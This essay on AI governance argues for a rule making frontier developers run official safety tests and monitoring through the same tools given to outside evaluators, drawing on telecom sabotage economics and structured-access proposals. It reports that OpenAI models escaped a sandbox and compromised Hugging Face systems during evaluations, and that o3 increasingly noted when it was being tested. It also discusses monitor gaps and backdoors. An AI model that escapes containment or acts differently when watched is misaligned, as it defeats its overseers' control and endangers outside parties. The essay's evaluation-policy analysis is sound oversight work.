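# Requiring AI developers to run their own safety tests through the tools they give outside evaluators

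## What a same-tools rule would require

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. They test their models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release and, increasingly, during training. Because a company has a stake in the results of its tests, outsiders also test the models or examine the company's safety practices. These external evaluators include the nonprofit METR, the research group Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They rely on the developer for the model, and often for records and computing power.

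A same-tools rule would require the developer to run its own official safety evaluations and monitoring through interfaces that authorised evaluators can use on the same terms. Problems with those tools would then affect the developer's own work as well as that of outside evaluators.

### Evaluations, monitoring and the tools behind them

A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network. Others measure disposition, such as whether the model deceives the people overseeing it or cheats on a task when it gets the chance. A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability, because it refused to try, or because the testers set the test up badly, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability. A test that misses a dangerous ability the model has produces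 a false negative. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) base much of their case for wider access on reducing false negatives.

Monitoring covers models that are already at work. Developers use their own models inside the company as agents that receive tasks, then write and run code with considerable autonomy. Some can reach production code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the systems that launch training runs. Monitors, often AI models themselves, read the record of what the agents do and flag anything suspicious. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) ask whether the monitors see the activity that matters, whether they recognise harm, and whether a flag reaches a reviewer in time for the reviewer to act.

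Strong monitors cost too much to run on everything, so developers run cheaper ones broadly and keep the strong ones for riskier work. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain them, and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that its monitors for reading the models' reasoning did not run on those evaluations.

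Evaluators and monitoring teams use much the same tools. A model interface is the channel for sending prompts and receiving answers, usually an API (a connection for programs rather than people). Interfaces differ in how much they expose. Black-box access shows only inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester see and alter the internals, including by training the model further.

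The test harness is the software around the interface that sets the tasks, gives the model its tools, enforces time limits and scores the results. Testers also need to know which version of the model they have. A checkpoint is a version saved during training, and two checkpoints of one model can behave quite differently. During one phase of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite this as a reason to test checkpoints during training. A helpful-only model, a version trained without the usual refusals, lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. A malicious evaluator would also want it for a cyberattack, so companies have reason to guard it.

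Logs store the transcripts, commands and flags. A monitor dashboard is the screen where staff review the flags and track how often the monitors are right. Small differences in these tools can change a finding. In METR's work, giving monitors access to the agents' reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour they caught from 52% to 80%. An evaluator whose copy of a monitor lacks that access is in effect testing a different monitor.

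### Three arrangements

In most outside testing so far, the evaluator has asked for access and the developer has decided case by case what to provide, for how long and on what terms. The companies' safety policies allow this. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for work with third parties "when available and feasible". Until recently, outside tests often took place shortly before public release, on the final checkpoint, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The testing period could also be short, as when Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

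Access on request can still be extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This was far more than black-box testing of a finished product, but each company could have declined or offered less.

Access parity gives evaluators whatever access the developer's own staff have for similar work, rather than leaving the choice to the developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would match evaluators' access to that of employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their makers intended. They add that the developer should supply any further information the evaluator requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, in which case it should explain the refusal.

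A mid-2026 essay, *Model access for third-parties*, lists reasons a company's staff may get more from its models than outsiders can. The company may release its best model months after its own staff began using it, or never. Safeguards may block outsiders' work, and prices or usage limits may keep them from running the model at the scale insiders do. Insiders may also have techniques, such as further training on a particular task, that get better results from the same model. The essay is mostly about outsiders using models to speed up their own research, but each of these gaps would also distort a safety test.

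Parity governs only what the evaluator gets. The developer can run its own tests however it likes, including moving them to new software and updating the evaluator's version later. This is a practical concern when outsiders work on a copy, because a developer's internal systems change constantly. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that keeping a remote test environment up to date is error-prone and possibly cumbersome, and that outsiders may struggle to verify that it matches the real one. Evaluators who work in the developer's offices on its live systems avoid much of this problem, but parity does not require the developer to keep doing its important work on the systems they can see.

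A same-tools rule would add an obligation on the developer's own testing, whose results would count as official only if they came through the interface shared with outside evaluators. The rule would have to define "official". The term would most naturally cover the test results a developer publishes, gives to a regulator or relies on when deciding to release a model, as well as the monitoring it cites as a safeguard. Exploratory research could be exempt. The rule would also have to specify what counts as access on the same terms, because insiders using a shared tool could still get faster queues, larger computing allowances, better documentation or quicker repairs. Telecoms regulators have had to define sameness in about this much detail under a rule known as equivalence of inputs.

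A developer could comply without handing over model weights, because an interface can permit deep tests while the weights stay on the company's machines, an approach researchers call structured access. Outside evaluators would need authorisation and would work under security conditions. Monitoring is a harder design problem. An evaluator who feeds fake misbehaviour into a live monitor may set off false alarms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could tag this traffic so that staff can filter the alerts. But if the monitor or its reviewers can see the tag, the evaluator is no longer seeing how they treat ordinary traffic.

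Developers may build some of the necessary infrastructure even without a rule. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects companies to rely less and less on trusting their own employees, and so to build interfaces that stay safe even when an adversary gains an employee's access. These interfaces would be easier to open to outsiders.

### One hacking test, three ways

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its new model can hack. Staff take a helpful-only checkpoint and set it to work, as an agent, on 100 practice networks in a sandbox, each with a hidden file to steal. The model steals 31. The company's policy calls for extra safeguards at 50, so it reports that the model falls well short. An outside evaluator wants to check. Unknown to everyone, the harness has a flaw: its time limit cuts the model off in many runs that it was about to win. (The case and all its numbers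 are invented.)

| Who decides | Access on request | Access parity | Same-tools rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer; it offers the release version, refusals included | The evaluator, from the versions open to the developer's risk staff | The developer, for its official test; the evaluator can run that same version and any other the interface offers to staff |
| Tools | The developer sets the interface; the evaluator builds its own harness | The evaluator, from the tools the risk staff have | The rule: both sides use the shared harness, and the evaluator may add its own |
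| Time allowed | The developer; five working days | The benchmark: as long as staff have for similar work | The rule: the tool stays open to the evaluator for as long as the developer uses it officially, with equal computing allowances |
| Data seen | The developer; outputs only | The benchmark: the logs that risk staff can read | The rule: the full record of the official run, as staff see it |

Under access on request, the evaluator records 22 thefts using its own harness. The model refused some tasks outright, and five days is too short to work out how many of the other failures were real. The evaluator can report only that it found nothing to contradict the developer. A reader would probably take that as confirmation, though it is very little evidence of whether the figure of 31 is right.

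With parity, the check works much better. The evaluator opens the logs, notices that many runs ended at the time limit, extends the limit and reruns the test on the same checkpoint. The model now steals 54 files, which puts it over the company's threshold. For the next model, however, the developer's staff have moved to a new harness, while the evaluator's accounts still lead to the old one, which no longer works properly. The developer owes the evaluator an update and may well intend to provide it, but the delay doesn't interrupt the developer's own testing or change the release date.

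The same-tools rule gives the same result for the first model, since the evaluator can still open the record, change the limit and rerun the test. With the second model, if the shared harness breaks, the developer has no official hacking score either, and its own policy may prevent it from releasing the model until someone repairs the harness. The developer can still move to a new harness, but the evaluator has to move at the same time.

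When a developer and an outside evaluator use the same tool, its faults can also affect both sets of results. An evaluator who reran the same test with the same settings would have got 31 again, and the agreement would have looked like independent confirmation. The arrangement must therefore let evaluators change the settings and bring their own tests.

### Where practice stands

No frontier developer works under a same-tools rule, as far as public documents show in early December 2026, but some have recently moved towards parity. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive it. OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.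 Its terms fall short of parity, giving these evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the head of another safety group complaining that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

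These arrangements, called embedded assessments when the evaluators work inside the company, cover what outsiders receive. Neither announcement commits the developer to run its own official tests with the tools the evaluators use.

### Why the rule might enforce itself

The case for adding such a commitment is that it could be self-enforcing, meaning the developer would comply out of self-interest, with little or no outside punishment. Promises of access are hard to police because an evaluator with a slow connection or a half-documented harness can seldom prove that the problem was deliberate, and often it wasn't. Under a same-tools rule, nobody has to prove intent, because the developer has to use the same slow connection. The developer needs test results to release a model and monitors to catch agents that misbehave, so it has its own reasons to keep both working.

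That reasoning holds only while the developer depends on the shared tool, and this dependence could end in at least two ways. The developer could build a private tool for its safety testing and use the shared one only to produce numbers for the record. Or, if it doesn't care enough about good safety tests, it could keep using the shared tool but let it deteriorate.

The claim could also fail even if the tools work perfectly, if the developer controls what evaluators may publish. Such control is common. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's reasoning on behalf of METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it made no redactions. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact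 non-public information from that review, and METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A same-tools rule would not change terms like these, because it governs only how evaluators reach their findings.

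## The economic theory of degraded access and shared tools

The idea that a developer would look after a shared tool because its own staff depend on it has a precedent in the economics of telephone networks. Regulators made telephone monopolies open their lines to competitors, and economists studied when a monopoly would give those competitors bad service. In their models, sharing the same equipment protects competitors under some conditions but not others.

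### What a regulator cannot see

Incentive regulation is the study of how to regulate a firm that knows more about its own business than the regulator does. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, set out the standard model. A firm makes something for the government at a cost C = β − e, where β is the job's inherent cost for that firm and e is the effort its manager puts into saving money. The regulator sees C but not β or e, so a manager whose job is inherently inexpensive can make less effort and claim that the job is expensive.

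If a regulator refunds all of a firm's costs, the manager has no reason to economise. A fixed price solves that problem, but it has to be high enough for a firm with a hard job, so a firm with an easy one keeps the difference, which economists call an information rent. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper for that year's economics prize, the regulator's best policy is to offer a menu of contracts. The most efficient firm picks a fixed price. Less efficient firms pick contracts that refund part of any overrun, so their managers make less effort than would be ideal. Some waste remains even under this policy, because eliminating it would cost the public more in rents than it saved.

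Quality is harder to regulate than cost when it can't be written into a contract, because a firm paid a fixed price can save money by letting quality slip. If customers can judge quality before they buy, the regulator can reward the firm for its sales, which rise with quality. If customers can judge it only afterwards, the regulator has one instrument for controlling both cost and quality, and must weaken the incentive to cut costs in order to protect quality. Evaluator access is closer to the second case, because an evaluator learns how good a test harness is only by working with it, and perhaps not even then. A developer that pays for outsiders' access and keeps whatever it saves has much the same incentive to let quality slip as the firm on a fixed price. Reimbursing the developer for the cost of access would remove that particular motive.

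Laffont and Tirole later extended their model to firms that must supply an input to competitors. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that work is probably the closest this literature comes to an argument for a same-tools rule. The firm wants to exaggerate the cost of access so that the regulator sets a high price for it. When competitors need new facilities or connections, the firm can exaggerate freely. But when they use the existing network just as the firm's own retail business does, claiming that the network is expensive makes the firm's own product look expensive to supply too. The regulator will then restrict that product's output, which gives the firm less reason to lie.

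A special portal for evaluators is like a new connection, in that the developer can say it is expensive, insecure or not ready yet without casting doubt on its own testing. If the developer and the evaluators use the same harness, a developer that tells a regulator the harness can handle only a few runs a day also reveals that its own safety claims rest on little testing.

### When a network owner spoils a rival's service

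Economists call poor service of this kind non-price discrimination, or sabotage. *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist* (Economides, 1998) models a monopolist that sells an essential input, such as local telephone connections, to competing firms, one of which is its own subsidiary. The monopolist charges every firm the same price but can impose an extra cost on the independent ones through delays, faults or poor connections. This cost brings the monopolist no direct revenue.

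Sabotage changes the monopolist's profit in three ways. The monopolist sells less of the input because total sales fall, but its subsidiary earns more on each sale because the market price rises, and the subsidiary also takes some of the rivals' customers. Economides proved that, under standard assumptions about demand, the gains outweigh the lost input sales whatever the price of the input. The monopolist therefore keeps making the input worse until the rivals leave the market. This holds even if the subsidiary is less efficient than the rivals, at least with linear demand.

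An example using the paper's linear formulas and invented numbers shows why sharing matters. Suppose the market price is 10 minus the total number of units sold, the input costs nothing to make, and each firm pays 2 per unit for it. The subsidiary faces one rival. With equal service, the rival sells 2 units, the subsidiary sells 4, and the monopolist earns 20 from its two businesses together. If bad service adds 1 to the rival's cost per unit, the rival sells only 1.33 units and the monopolist's profit rises to 21.4. If it adds 3, the rival stops selling and the monopolist earns 25. But if the same fault adds 1 to both the rival's and the subsidiary's cost per unit, the monopolist's profit drops to 16.8. Economides proved that whenever demand is linear, the monopolist has no incentive to raise costs for every firm when its own subsidiary is among them.

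Later work predicted sabotage under narrower conditions. Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001), in *Regulation, Vertical Integration and Sabotage*, modeled firms that sell differentiated products and compete on price, and found an incentive for sabotage only when a regulator holds down the price of the input. A monopolist free to set that price can presumably profit by raising it and has no need to degrade the input. This result conflicts less with Economides than it appears to, because the monopolist in Economides's model does not set the input price.

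Mandy (2000), in *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg*, found that theory alone cannot settle whether sabotage is profitable. A monopolist that drives its rivals out also loses them as customers, and if the input earns a good margin, this loss can exceed the gain from reduced competition. Using data from American telecommunications, Mandy concluded that discrimination was likely unless policy gave the firm a reason to refrain. Such policies include penalties, competition in supplying the input, and requiring the monopolist to run its input business separately from the business that competes with its rivals, as Britain's regulator later partly did with BT.

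Whether sabotage is profitable also depends on its form. Mandy and Sappington (2007), in *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries*, compared raising a rival's costs with making its product less attractive to customers. Raising costs is typically profitable. Making the product less attractive is often profitable when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, but not when they compete on price, because a rival with a worse product cuts its price and takes business from the saboteur's subsidiary.

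How bad the service gets also depends on what the regulator can detect. *On the Merits of Vertical Divestiture* (Sappington, 2006) models a network owner that can raise rivals' costs up to some limit before the regulator notices. The owner raises them to that limit if it also runs a retail business, and doesn't raise them at all if it has no stake in retail.

### When both sides get the same bad service

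A rule that outsiders must get the same service as insiders doesn't stop a firm from giving everyone bad service. Sappington and Weisman (2005), in *Self-Sabotage*, asked when a firm would deliberately raise the cost or lower the quality of an input that both its rivals and its own retail arm use. In their basic model, with linear demand and the input sold at cost, the firm won't do this unless the change raises its rivals' costs by more than its own.

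How much faster the rival's cost must rise than the firm's own depends on how similar their products are. For two firms in otherwise symmetric positions, let θ measure similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-sabotage is profitable once the rival's cost rises more than (2 − θ²)/θ times as fast as the firm's own. This threshold is 3.5 when θ is 0.5 and about 1.3 when θ is 0.9. Economides's reassuring result about shared inputs is consistent with this, since all the firms in that model use the input in the same proportion and a fault costs each of them the same amount per unit.

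Sappington and Weisman also give reasons why the same poor service might hurt rivals more than the firm that supplies it. The rivals may use more of the input for each unit they sell, run closer to bankruptcy, or serve customers who care more about quality. The firm may even accept the larger share of the damage if it gains elsewhere, for instance by moving its best managers from the regulated business to an unregulated one.

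All of this has counterparts in AI. If the shared harness is poorly documented, the developer's staff can ask the person who built it, while an evaluator with three weeks to finish may spend a week working out what a setting does. A developer could also move its best engineers from safety tools to products without meaning to harm evaluators. The tools would get worse for both staff and evaluators, but evaluators have fewer ways around the problems.

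### Evaluators are not rivals

An external evaluator such as METR doesn't compete with the developer for customers, so the developer can't win sales by frustrating it, as a firm can by frustrating a rival in the sabotage models. The developer's most likely motives are fear of bad findings, leaks and delay. A finding may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. Evaluators may also accidentally reveal what an unreleased model can do or how the company trained it, and their questions take up staff time when a launch is close.

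A developer also has less to lose from frustrating evaluators than a telephone monopoly has from ruining its competitors, because the monopoly loses paying customers for its lines. The developer mainly loses goodwill, meaning the trust of customers, governments and staff that outside testing brings. Goodwill does matter to some degree, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all given METR access that they could have refused. But a company can get some of the goodwill by announcing the access, before anyone knows how well it works.

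In Beard and colleagues' model, a monopolist turns to sabotage when regulation prevents the easier option of charging more. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, whose easier option is to refuse access. As long as access is on request, a developer can turn down an unwelcome test or offer only five days with a finished model, so it has little need to degrade access covertly. Access parity removes that option, and a developer that still doesn't want to be tested might then turn to slow queues and half-documented tools. A duty to grant access could therefore produce more hidden degradation than before. This is a strong theoretical reason to go beyond parity and also require developers to run their own safety tests through the tools they give outside evaluators.

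Degraded access is also harder to detect here than in telecoms. A phone company's competitor and that competitor's customers can hear the crackle on the line, but an evaluator whose harness cuts the model off too early gets a reassuring score, much like one a harmless model would get. In Sappington's terms, the limit on how far a firm can degrade service unnoticed is probably high.

Evaluators might be able to enforce good access themselves by threatening to leave. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) described agreements that last without courts or regulators. Each party stays until the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In the simplest repeated case, cheating brings a one-time gain g, the honest relationship is worth b in each later period, and a benefit next period is worth δ times as much as one today. Cheating then brings no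 net gain as long as g is no more than δb/(1 − δ). In a later chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) specified that the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation.

This remedy is weak when goodwill is worth less to the developer than the expected damage from findings, because b is then negative and the developer would rather the evaluator left. A same-tools rule relies instead on the developer's own need for a working tool. The rule is self-enforcing in a looser sense than Telser's, because the law creates the arrangement and the developer can't openly leave it. But the developer can still leave secretly by building a separate tool for its own tests.

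The rule might help evaluators stay independent in one respect. Laffont and Tirole also modelled regulators who collude with the firms they regulate, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the "bribe" in that model can be any favour, such as a lucrative job. For an evaluator, access to the next model is such a favour. A developer that must keep the shared tool open to every authorised evaluator can no longer reward a lenient one with better access, although it could still reward one with money if it paid the evaluator's fees.

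### A small model of the choice

A toy model can show how these forces combine. The numbers below are an illustration and don't estimate anything about a real company.

Let q be the quality of a testing tool. The tool is worth 10q to the developer, because good tests catch problems before customers do. It costs 10q² to build and maintain, so each improvement costs more than the last. If the developer gives outsiders access of quality q, it gains goodwill worth q and expects to lose 4q from the problems they publish.

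Under access on request, the developer sets quality separately for its staff and for outsiders. For its staff, it chooses the q that maximizes 10q − 10q². An extra unit of quality brings in 10 and loses 20q, so the developer stops at q = 0.5, where its payoff is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. For outsiders, each unit of quality brings in 1 and loses 4, so the developer sets their quality to 0.

The same-tools rule forces a single value of q on both groups, and the payoff becomes

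10q − 10q² + 1q − 4q = 7q − 10q².

An extra unit is now worth 7 and still costs 20q, so the best choice is q = 0.35. The payoff is 2.45 − 1.225 = 1.225. Outsiders now get 0.35 instead of nothing, and the developer has no motive to give them less, provided it actually uses the same tool.

But the quality of testing by the developer's own staff drops from 0.5 to 0.35. Equality comes partly from making that testing worse, much like self-sabotage in the telephone models. Staff lose 0.15 and outsiders gain 0.35, so the public benefits if a unit of outside quality is worth more than about 43% of a unit of inside quality. That threshold seems fairly low when outsiders can catch errors that the company has missed or would prefer not to report. It is harder to meet if evaluators mostly repeat the developer's tests.

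The expected loss from publication matters most. If L is this loss per unit of quality (4 in the case above), the developer's best choice of quality is (11 − L)/20, or zero once L reaches 11. The last column shows what the developer would gain by secretly keeping a private tool of quality 0.5 and letting the shared one fall to 0, before any extra cost or penalty.

| Expected loss per unit of quality (L) | Quality of the shared tool | Developer's payoff under the rule | Gain from a private tool |
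|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.025 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.225 | 1.275 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 2.275 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 2.500 |

When L is 1, goodwill exactly covers the loss and the rule is fully self-enforcing. The developer would willingly give good access anyway, so the rule does little beyond making the offer dependable. When L is 12, the rule is worse than no rule, because outsiders still get nothing and the developer no longer tests properly either. The rule improves outside access when L is between 1 and 11, but throughout that range the developer can gain by cheating.

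### The parallel tool

In the main case, with L = 4, a private tool restores the developer's payoff to 2.5, which is 1.275 more than the 1.225 it gets by obeying the rule. Cheating is therefore worthwhile unless the extra cost of running a second tool plus the expected penalty exceeds 1.275. Suppose the second tool costs an extra 0.3 and the regulator has a one in four chance of finding it. To deter cheating, the penalty then has to be above (1.275 − 0.3) / 0.25 = 3.9, which is more than the whole testing programme is worth to the developer.

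In this model, a developer that cares more about testing is more of a worry, because it has more to gain from secretly building a private tool, even though it is also more likely to maintain the shared one well. If the benefit of the tool doubles from 10q to 20q, the developer would choose a quality of 1 on its own and 0.85 under the rule, which is much better for everybody than 0.35. But the gain from a private tool rises from 1.275 to 2.775, because the developer now gives up more when it holds back the quality of its own tests.

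A developer can reduce its dependence on the shared harness in several ways, some of which don't require secrecy. If the rule exempts exploratory research, staff could run a dangerous-capability test on a private harness and call it research. They could then use the results to decide which official tests to run on the shared harness, and with what settings. Every official number would still come from the shared harness, but the developer would no longer need it to learn what its model can do.

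Duplicating a monitoring system will cost a developer more than duplicating a test harness. A second harness is largely a copy of some software, which is cheap, plus computing time for the runs. A second monitoring system has to process the traffic of thousands of agents again, and it needs a second team to review the flags. Strong monitors are already too expensive to run on everything, so the developer would notice the added cost. On this reasoning, the rule should be closer to self-enforcing for monitoring than for testing.

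Regulators could also reduce the gain from cheating, for example by cutting the losses that do nothing for safety. Suppose that of the expected loss of 4, bad findings account for 2 and leaks and delays for 1 each. If good security and prompt scheduling removed the leaks and delays, L would fall to 2, quality would rise to 0.45, and the gain from cheating would fall to 0.475. Letting the developer suppress bad findings would also lower L and make the rule look even more self-enforcing, but evaluators could no longer tell the public what they had found.

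A minimum quality for the shared tool would help too. Suppose the regulator requires at least 0.35, which the developer would have chosen anyway in the main case, and a developer with a good private tool can make a worse copy for free. A cheating developer must now let outsiders use the copy and bear the net loss of 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, which cuts its gain from the private tool from 1.275 to 0.225. But someone has to measure the quality, which Laffont and Tirole's regulator found so hard. A regulator could at least check rough signs of it, such as how many runs fail and how long repairs take.

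The rule can work without enforcement when publication harms the developer little more than the resulting goodwill helps it, or when a second tool would be very expensive. Otherwise, inspectors have to check the shared tool and also look for a private one. Records of computing use might reveal a private tool, as might the documents behind a release decision, if they cite results that the shared tool never produced.

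### The incentive not to look

A more worrying objection is that developers might stop building tools that reveal bad news. The last row of the table gives a numerical example. When the expected damage from each improvement in the test exceeds what the developer gains in knowledge and goodwill, the developer prefers to have no test.

The economic model represents quality as a single number, but a developer has many tests and can maintain some better than others. If one test checks whether an AI system gives polite answers (L = 1) and another checks whether it can help build a weapon (L = 12), the developer would keep the first in excellent condition and drop the second. An inspector who counted working tools would still find plenty, and a respectable average could hide the missing weapon test.

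Access on request doesn't have this problem in the same form, because bad results can stay inside the company. Even then, a finding may trigger the company's own safety policy or turn up later in court, so the company is probably already somewhat reluctant to look. A same-tools rule would increase that reluctance by making it easier for outsiders to find what the staff can find.

The ratchet effect is the nearest thing to this in the economics of regulation. A firm that shows it can produce cheaply in one year gets a tougher target the next, so it avoids showing what it can do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that in Laffont and Tirole's two-period model, no first-period contract will get every type of firm to reveal its true costs if the regulator can't commit beyond the current period. A regulator may do better by promising to stay partly ignorant, for example by reviewing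 a price cap only rarely.

The parallel is imperfect in two ways. The firm in the ratchet model knows its costs and conceals them, whereas a developer that avoids a test may not know whether its AI model is dangerous. The remedy is also unattractive for AI. Consumers pay somewhat too much if a regulator stays ignorant about the cost of phone calls, but a regulator that promised to stay ignorant about a dangerous AI model, or to leave the safeguards alone after a bad result, would defeat the purpose of the test.

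The better reply is that the law could make certain tests compulsory. A developer would then have to run a weapons test, for example, through the shared interface before release, whether or not it wanted the result. In the illustration with L = 12, a required quality of 0.35 would give the developer a payoff of −1.575. It would still comply if releasing the model was worth more than 1.575 to it, which is presumably true of any model it expects to sell widely.

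Requiring developers to test has an economic justification apart from the shared-tools rule. The benefit of 10q in the illustration counts only what the developer gains from testing, but part of the harm from a bad model would fall on other people. Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, study a firm that could cause large losses to third parties, takes precautions that the regulator can't observe, and has limited liability, so it may never pay for all the damage. Without regulation, such a firm will tend to take too few precautions. There is no reason to expect a developer in that position to choose the right amount of testing, with or without shared tools.

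A developer can meet a testing requirement with a weak test, because a regulator can check that a test took place more easily than it can check that the testers tried hard to bring out the dangerous behaviour. A same-tools rule would help if the interface lets evaluators add their own tests, since the developer could no longer prevent a question from being investigated by declining to write a test for it. To obstruct evaluators, the developer would have to let the whole interface deteriorate, which would also impair its own compulsory tests.

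Making the tests compulsory doesn't remove the motive for a private tool either. With a minimum quality of 0.35 and free copying, the gain from a secret tool is 0.225 whether L is 4 or 12, because the developer has to face the outsiders' findings in both cases. Cheating only gives its own staff better information. A developer that would rather not know may not want even that, and the regulator's main difficulty would then be that nobody in the company wants to do the compulsory tests well.

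## Design proposals for structured and employee-like access

The main proposals for outside access to AI models describe most of the parts that a same-tools rule would need, because they address how an outsider can test a model thoroughly while the model stays with the company. None of them would require the developer's own staff to use the outsiders' tools. The proposed access has deepened over time, from an interface for researchers in 2023 to desks inside the company in 2026.

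### A research interface

In 2022, AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, which he defined as constructing "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls should stop the user from doing harm with the system, and from escaping the controls by modifying or copying it. The definition leaves open whether the user gets a current model, a fast connection or accurate documentation.

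In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to find out what access safety researchers need. They collected 66 papers, starting with work that five AI organisations had published since 2020 and adding relevant papers that cited it. For each paper, they recorded which models the researchers studied, how the researchers accessed them and what that access let them do. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

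Industry researchers worked on their own organisation's models in 26 of their 37 papers. Academics did so in one of their 18 papers, and mostly used open-source models, which anyone can download and inspect. Only six papers relied entirely on an API, and five of those were evaluations. Bucknall and Trager concluded that many evaluations need little more than sampling, which means automatically sending prompts to a model and collecting its answers.

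That conclusion is less convincing now, and the evidence for it was never very strong. Published papers show what researchers managed to do with the access they had, but not which projects they gave up. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access was a major factor in which projects they pursued. Bucknall and Trager also collected the papers in April 2023, before long-running agents were common, and they warned that sampling might not be enough for models that use tools.

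Their list of needs has held up better. They recommended that developers build a "research API" with these features:

- information about the model, including exactly which one the researcher is using, how large it is, how the company fine-tuned it and what data went into it
- the probabilities behind each output, and control over how the model picks its next word
- stable versions that stay available after the company releases a newer model
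- fine-tuning, meaning further training on the researcher's own data
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

They left out viewing or altering a model's internals, because this access is sensitive and the methods that use it were immature. The first item on the list matters in practice. One researcher published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed the company had trained it with human feedback. Credible sources later told the researcher that the company hadn't, which left the explanation without a basis.

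Bucknall and Trager suggested that the research API could use the same back-end (the servers and software behind an interface) as the company's commercial API, or run as a separate service. They thought a separate service might be preferable if heavy security would slow down the commercial one. But a company can neglect a separate service without losing customers. A common back-end would protect researchers to some extent, since paying customers complain about outages. It would give less protection to the features evaluators need most, such as unreleased checkpoints and helpful-only models, because ordinary customers don't use them. Besides the evaluators, probably only the developer's own safety staff would notice if those features stopped working, which is a good practical reason for staff and evaluators to use the same interface.

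### Three levels of access, and a minimum standard

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels to make it specific. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: prompts, answers and written reasoning; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; safety filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, control of sampling, output probabilities, the filters' responses | White-box: full access to internal signals, fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines, the filters themselves |
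| Training data | Topics and sources left out; risky topics included | Nothing further | A detailed breakdown of the data and how the company prepared it |
| Set-up | The standing instructions and tools the model gets | Settings and connections to tools and data | The design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
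| Safeguards | A list, with the filters' design and performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

Even AL1 requires substantial access, including helpful-only versions and 20 business days of testing, about four times what outside evaluators of some Claude models had received.

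Deeper access can also save time, as the output probabilities in AL2 show. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one, because the chance of 3,000 safe answers in a row is about 5% (0.999^3000). An evaluator who can read the probabilities may see the 0.1% after a single prompt. The saving is smaller for long agent tasks, whose outcome depends on thousands of word choices.

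Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers and AL3 more experimental. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They also warned that one kind of access can't simply replace another. Evaluators would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in a model) by prompting the model, even if they had all its training data. A full set of internal reports would also be of little use to an evaluator with only three days to read them.

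Even at AL3, the evaluator gets the records of the developer's tests but no stated right to run the developer's test harness, an omission that matters a lot for a same-tools rule. In the earlier invented hacking case, an AL3 evaluator could read the transcripts and see that the time limit had cut many runs short. To learn what the model would have done with more time, the evaluator would have to rebuild the harness from its description and hope that the copy behaved like the original.

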